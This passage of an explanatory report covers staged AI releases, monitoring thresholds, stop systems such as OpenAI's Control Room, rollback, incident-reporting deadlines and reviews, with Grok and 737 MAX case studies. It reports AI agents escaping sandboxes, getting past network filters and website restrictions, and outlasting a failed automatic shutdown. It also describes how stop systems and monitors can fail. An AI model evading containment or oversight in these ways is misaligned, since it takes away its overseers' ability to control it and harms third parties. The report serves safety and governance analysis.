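Restricting the whole model is safer if the developer doubts its safeguards, because most attackers never get a chance to test them. It also makes monitoring easier, since the developer knows every customer. But everyone else also loses the model's harmless uses, and the selected organisations gain an advantage over competitors. OpenAI's approach gives far more people the benefits, if the limits on dangerous functions work. Neither approach protects against an attacker who takes over a trusted customer's account, a threat OpenAI lists among those it plans for.

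Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* compares Daybreak and Glasswing with a similar Google programme for vetted defenders. It concludes that developers now deliberately keep the models businesses can buy off the shelf slightly less capable than they know their systems can be. This drawback of limited release most affects small organisations that have important systems to protect but no place in a programme.

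Internal use of Mythos Preview also revealed serious faults while Anthropic could still train against them. *Claude Mythos alignment welfare system card* (2026), a web summary of Anthropic's safety report, reports that all the severe incidents involved earlier versions that Anthropic was using internally, before the final rounds of training. In one incident, the model escaped from a sandbox and leaked information.

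The summary also reports that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment risk. Anthropic compared it to a skilled mountain guide, who makes fewer mistakes than a novice but leads clients on more dangerous climbs. People tend to give a model more freedom as they come to trust it, so a good record from a stage when users checked every action is weak evidence of how the model will behave in a later stage, when they let it work alone overnight.

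### When stages mislead

Early users are rarely typical. Staff know how the model works, write clear instructions and notice its mistakes. Security organisations know even more about the risks of an agent with wide access. The ChatGPT plans in Astra's second group were all paid, so the early results included few free users. If some free users are more likely to follow bad advice or to use the model when they are distressed, the early failure rate will be too low. The developer can recruit such groups for a supervised trial and report their results separately.

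Some harms take longer to appear than any stage can practically last. A person might come to depend on a chatbot for emotional support only after months of daily use, and a programmer might lose skills over several years. Waiting to see whether such harms appear would delay every release by months or years. The developer can instead keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old model after the launch and compare them with users of the new model at three, six and twelve months. If it gives everyone the new model at once, it can't make this comparison and may never learn whether the model caused a later change in users.

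An attacker who finds a way round the safeguards during a limited stage may also keep it secret until the model has more functions, knowing that the developer would repair the weakness. A trial with no reported attacks is therefore almost no evidence about determined misuse. The developer has to pay people, or run other models, to attack the full version before opening each new function. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a high-end chip for one part of its automated search for ways round Astra's safeguards, counting only the computing used by the model under attack. It found new prompts that drew out help with attacks, and added protections against them. That search is better evidence than several weeks without a reported attack, though it can't show that no such prompts remain.

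### Weights that nobody can recall

A staged release depends on the developer being able to stop, and a developer that publishes the weights loses that ability. Anyone can then keep a copy, remove the safeguards with further training, and use the model where nobody is monitoring it.

Suppose a missed fault causes 10 units of harm a week. If the developer runs the model itself and withdraws it after three weeks, the harm totals 30 units. If it publishes the weights and people use them for two years, the harm totals 10 × 104 = 1,040 units, about 35 times as much. For the same benefit, the developer should therefore publish the weights only if the probability of such a fault is about a 35th of what it would accept when running the model itself. The factor would be smaller if most people switched to a corrected version, but anyone exploiting the fault would keep the old one.

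A developer that plans to publish weights can first offer the model through its own service for some months, study how people use it, and publish the weights only if the results are good. This gives little information about what people will do after removing the safeguards, so the developer also has to try removing them itself. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version of the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that it still did not reach the High level. That test covered only the training methods OpenAI knew at the time, and people can apply better ones to the same weights for years. The safety margin for published weights therefore has to allow for improvements that outsiders might make during the model's useful life. A developer that runs its own model can instead test it again every few months.

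## Monitor the released model and withdraw it if needed

A release is only as reversible as its slowest step. If a released model turns out to be harmful, the damage it does before the developer withdraws it is

harm = rate × traffic × days taken to notice, decide and withdraw.

Suppose a model causes 20 serious incidents per million conversations, people hold 100 million conversations a day, and the developer takes four days. The total is

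20 × 100 × 4 = 8,000 incidents.

If only 1% of the traffic had reached the model, there would have been 80.

Shortening a step that is already short achieves little. Suppose noticing the harm takes two days, deciding to withdraw the model takes one and withdrawing it takes one, which is close to what happened with the GPT-4o update. A developer that cuts the withdrawal to a minute prevents about 2,000 of the 8,000 incidents. If it instead notices the harm in half a day, it prevents 3,000.

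Stopping a model can take much longer than detecting a problem, as OpenAI found on 20 September 2026. An agent in training found a gap in the company's network filters and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

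### What to prepare before release

The developer should first define what it will count as a serious incident. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants. The company that made COMPAS replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for each racial group, meaning that a given score implied the same risk. They disagreed because they had chosen different definitions of fairness. If a developer has not defined a serious incident before launch, its staff may have a similar argument while the incidents continue.

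Each measure then needs a level that triggers a stop. Suppose tests predicted 2 serious incidents per million conversations, and an AI grader reads a random million of each day's conversations. Even if the forecast is exactly right, the count will reach 5 or more by chance on about 5% of days. With the level set at 5, a developer watching 20 such measures would make 20 × 365 = 7,300 checks a year and get about 380 false alarms, so staff would soon ignore them.

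With a stop level of 10, chance alone would trigger a stop about once every three years. If the true rate is 20 per million, the count will still reach 10 on 99.5% of days, so the developer will almost certainly find out on the first day. If the rate only doubled, to 4 per million, the count would reach 10 on fewer than 1 day in 100, so the developer should also check weekly totals to catch smaller rises. These figures assume that the grader recognises every incident.

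A developer could use two levels for each measure, as in this invented example:

| Measure | Level that prompts an investigation | Level that stops the model or function |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents in a million graded conversations | 5 in a day | 10 in a day |
| The gravest kind of harm | Any report | One confirmed case |
| An agent exceeding its permissions | Any serious alert | Staff cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
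| Dangerous test requests that get past the filters | Twice the usual share | Half of them |
| Complaints about one fault | Twice the usual number in a day | Staff confirm serious harm |

SecurityWeek describes the 30-minute limit, which is OpenAI's rule for its own research. The test requests would reveal a filter failure, such as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers that nobody had noticed. Averages can also hide a problem in one group of users. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that teachers and programmers use the same model very differently, so the developer should report important measures separately for each main group.

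Somebody with the authority to stop the model has to be available at all hours, including weekends. Otherwise, finding an executive can become the slowest step in stopping it. It makes sense to let this person stop the model alone but require a colleague's agreement to keep it running past a stop level.

The developer also needs a replacement for a model it withdraws. As Vadlamani and colleagues note, it has to correct a released model faster than it can fully retrain it. It can switch off one function, add a filter or change the system instructions, but a fault in the model's general behaviour may require a return to the previous version. The developer needs enough computers to serve everyone with that version, which also has to work with any memories, tools and customer software that have changed since. It can check this before the launch by moving 1% of users back to the old model and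 timing the switch. It should also keep the old model's safeguards up to date, or a rollback could reopen a weakness that attackers already know about.

### How OpenAI monitors its models

OpenAI's November 2026 account describes monitoring at each stage, with more emphasis on after-the-fact investigations once a model is public. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), AI agents and human reviewers look for people who use a model for cyberattacks, for biological weapons, or to copy its abilities into another model without permission. They also look for misbehavior by the model itself. These investigations can combine evidence from several accounts, which a filter that judges one request at a time cannot do. But because they often find harm only after it has happened, they are better at preventing later incidents than the first one.

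OpenAI has built a central stop system for research, which it describes in *Control Room*. When a monitor or a staff member decides to stop a job, the system marks it as ended. The next time the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks the mark and refuses. This takes up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs that Control Room covers. This is a sensible default because a stop system that depends on a working connection to the thing it stops can fail just when staff need it.

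Control Room covers research, and 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's public services have a separate way to take down a model. The 35 seconds therefore doesn't measure how long OpenAI needs to withdraw a product. Replacing GPT-4o for everyone took about a day.

For its long-task model, OpenAI built a monitor that reads the whole course of a task instead of judging each action alone. OpenAI says the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. Leaving this decision to the user works well when the user would suffer from a mistake. But if the model is about to damage someone else's system, a user who wants the task finished is the wrong person to decide whether it continues.

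Anthropic's regular risk reports can also catch some problems after release, though more slowly. A report every few months comes too late to stop a harmful model, but it can reveal a safeguard that failed without causing visible harm, as one did with the classifiers.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Developers also have to report some incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53 requires them to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice report to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

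| Rule | Kind of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
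| EU Code | A person's death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Under the Code, the developer then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

These deadlines are too long to limit the harm from an ongoing incident. In the opening example, a developer that waited 15 days to act would allow 20 × 100 × 15 = 30,000 incidents. The reports mainly help regulators and other companies prevent future incidents.

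The reporting deadlines also start to run only when the developer discovers the incident or learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors badly has less to report and misses no deadline for incidents it doesn't notice. Discovery and notification can take months. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics in June 2026, and that the authorities heard about it in September.

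SB 53 also covers a narrow range of incidents. An incident is critical only if it involves a catastrophe, if stolen weights or a loss of control over a model cause death or injury, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that flatters millions of people would probably not qualify. The EU Code is broader because it includes serious harm to health and fundamental rights.

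OpenAI has added voluntary deadlines for publishing cases in which its models misbehave. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company aims to publish a case within six business days if it needs no further investigation, and within 12 if it needs minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, take longer. Any employee can propose a case, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about whether to publish it.

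This goes further than the law, since the public sees the result. But the first six cases, published in September 2026, dated back as far as the previous October, so they show little about whether OpenAI will meet its new deadlines. OpenAI also allows itself longer to publish the incidents most likely to have victims outside the company. There is a fair reason for the delay, since an early announcement could tell attackers about a security hole that the other organisation has not yet closed. OpenAI can at least notify that organisation privately at once.

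Courts may also become involved. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped test environments, and the state asked for a court order requiring safeguards.

### Grok's image editing

On 29 December 2025, users of the social network X got a feature that let them alter real photographs with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Many used it to undress women and children in the pictures or put them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly.

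| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | The editing feature becomes available |
| 9 January 2026 | xAI restricts it to paying users |
| 14 January 2026 | xAI adds technical limits on undressing people |

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok had shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. It did so in nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were about 3 million sexualised images of adults or children in the eleven days before the first restriction. It based this on a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million, of which its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised.

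The sample is so large that chance adds an error of only about 1% to the total. The classification matters more, because people can disagree about whether a picture of someone in a bikini is sexualised. The estimate of about 23,000 images that appeared to show children rests on roughly 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 18,500 to 27,500. Even 18,500 such images would be an enormous amount of serious harm.

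The delay can't have come from failing to notice the misuse, because the images were public, on a network that Musk also owned, and the requests arrived in huge numbers. At the average rate of about 270,000 sexualised images a day, switching the feature off after two days would have prevented more than 80% of those made before 9 January. xAI first restricted the feature to paying users, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it but still let those who paid make the same pictures. It didn't limit what Grok would do until 16 days after the launch.

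Governments reacted within days. Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026) reports that Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok, and that the further restrictions came after Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the situation "disgusting and shameful". This sequence suggests that public pressure influenced xAI, though it doesn't show what the company would have done without that pressure. A government that blocks a whole chatbot also removes its harmless uses, because only the developer can switch off a single function.

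A tester could have checked for this harm before the launch without a sophisticated forecast, by asking Grok to undress someone in a photograph. A stop rule could have been equally simple, such as disabling the editing of photographs of real people after the first confirmed sexual image of a child.

### Continuing after a first failure

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that a regulator can keep a product in use after a disaster even when it forecasts more. In October 2018, a MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 7 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive telling crews how to respond if the plane's new flight-control system misfired. According to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019), the FAA then predicted 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years in a fleet of 4,800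 planes if nobody fixed the fault.

TravelPulse's *Document Shows FAA Predicted More Fatal Boeing 737 MAX Crashes* dates the analysis to 3 December. Flights continued while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Regulators grounded the MAX within days.

The FAA's head, Steve Dickson, later defended the decision. According to Aerospace America, the agency had believed the directive was enough. The forecast of 15 crashes assumed no fix, and the FAA expected one, so the relevant figure was the risk until the new software was ready. If the 15.4 accidents forecast over 45 years were spread evenly, there would be one about every three years, which gives about a 9% chance of a crash in the 14 weeks between the analysis and the second crash. The fleet was much smaller than 4,800 at the time, so the forecast implied an even lower chance.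 Someone looking at those numbers could have thought a few more months of flying acceptable.

This reasoning is flawed because a risk of several per cent that hundreds of people will die is very large when airlines have other planes to fly. Peter DeFazio, who led the congressional investigation, said that similar analyses of other planes had predicted 10 or fewer fatal accidents. The forecast was also probably too low. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* cites estimates that the MAX had about two fatal accidents per million flights before its grounding, 20 times the previous model's rate of one per 10 million. The MAX's rate is very uncertain, however, because it is based on only two accidents.

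A first disaster should change a decision-maker's mind more than an ordinary bad result. Suppose a developer thought before release that its model had a 5% chance of containing a serious fault. (These figures are invented.) A faulty model would cause a disaster in its first year half the time, and a sound one would do so once in 100 years. If a disaster happens in that year, the odds that the model is faulty become

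(5 ÷ 95) × (50 ÷ 1) ≈ 2.6,

a probability of about 72%. The argument that justified the release no longer applies. The developer should therefore suspend the model, or at least the function involved, and require new evidence before restarting it.

Telling users to be careful is weak evidence that a risk has been reduced. The FAA's directive depended on crews recognising a rare fault and responding correctly within a short time. If an AI company responds to an accident by adding a warning label or giving the model a new instruction, it should test whether people or the model follow it under realistic conditions.

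The comparison with aircraft is limited because investigators can usually connect a crash to a plane, whereas a chatbot's part in a death may remain unclear for months. With a billion users, some will also, by coincidence, die soon after using a chatbot. A single death is therefore a reason to investigate immediately, and a reason to withdraw the model if it plausibly contributed to the death and could harm others in the same way.

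### What monitoring cannot do

Outsiders could count Grok's images because it posted them in public. But most chatbot conversations are private, and someone who gets bad medical advice may never connect it with a later illness. If only 1 in 50 affected people complains, the 8,000 incidents in the opening example would produce 160 complaints, spread over four days and several support teams. A small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the developer also searches for harm.

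Searching means looking at what people wrote, often about their health, work or relationships. A developer can have software read a random sample, remove names and let staff see only the cases it flags. This protects most users, but some of the most useful investigations need more information. OpenAI's reviewers can link several accounts to one attacker only by keeping records of who did what. People who feel watched may also stop asking for help, or move to a service with weaker monitoring. The developer should say what it examines and how long it keeps the data. It should also list the customers and products it can't monitor, because finding no harm there is little evidence that none occurred.

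Users may also object when a developer withdraws a model. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, then restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days after users complained. Some people had grown attached to it. Withdrawal can also disrupt businesses that have built software around one model's behaviour. Developers should consider these losses when deciding whether to withdraw a model. But people can become attached to a model because of its fault, such as a tendency to flatter them, so strong protest is poor evidence that the model is good for them. A developer can make withdrawal easier by explaining beforehand when it might happen, letting users export their work, and giving notice if the fault isn't urgent.

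Some harm also continues after the model is withdrawn. xAI could stop Grok from making new pictures, but it could not delete every copy people had saved. A rollback also can't close a security hole that attackers have already used, or recall published weights. If one incident can do most of the damage, the developer has to prevent it, because withdrawing the model afterward, however quickly, would be too late.

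### Review the decision afterwards

A few months after each release, the developer should compare its forecast with what happened and work out the underestimation ratio. The reviewers can then look for the cause of any error, such as unusual users, a faulty simulation or a change after testing, and correct the next forecast.

A single large error doesn't prove that the forecasters did badly. If they gave a 5% chance to a ratio above 10, about 1 release in 20 should exceed 10. But if 4 in 20 do, the developer's margins are probably too narrow, because accurate forecasts with independent errors would produce 4 or more only about 1.6% of the time. The developer can discover this only if it records its uncertainty before each release and later reviews every release, including those without incidents. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says that the company may hold a retrospective after an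 incident "if needed". A fixed review date for every release would be better, since a team is least likely to see the need for a review when its own decision went badly.

As with the GPT-4o update, the review should judge the decision separately from its result. For the MAX, the reviewer should set aside the second crash. After the first, the FAA had an estimate of many more and a temporary measure that relied on crews. It needed strong evidence that the measure worked, not just a belief that the directive was enough. Letting the flights continue would therefore have been a poor decision even if the new software had arrived before another accident. For Grok, the reviewer can set aside the 3 million images and ask whether anyone had tested the most obvious misuse.

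The developer has to preserve the evidence as it stood on the day of the decision: the test results, the forecast, the objections, the reasons for the decision and the name of whoever made it. Reviewers could then read this record and say what they would have done before they learn the outcome. Famous failures are hard to keep secret from reviewers, but the method works for ordinary releases and can reveal careless decisions that happened to turn out well.

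Finally, the developer can turn each failure into a test for the next model, as OpenAI did with its long-task model. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI also found an underlying cause, which was that the model remembered its instructions less reliably during long tasks, and trained it to remember them better. Past failures should make up only part of the next model's tests, because its worst failure may be one nobody has seen.
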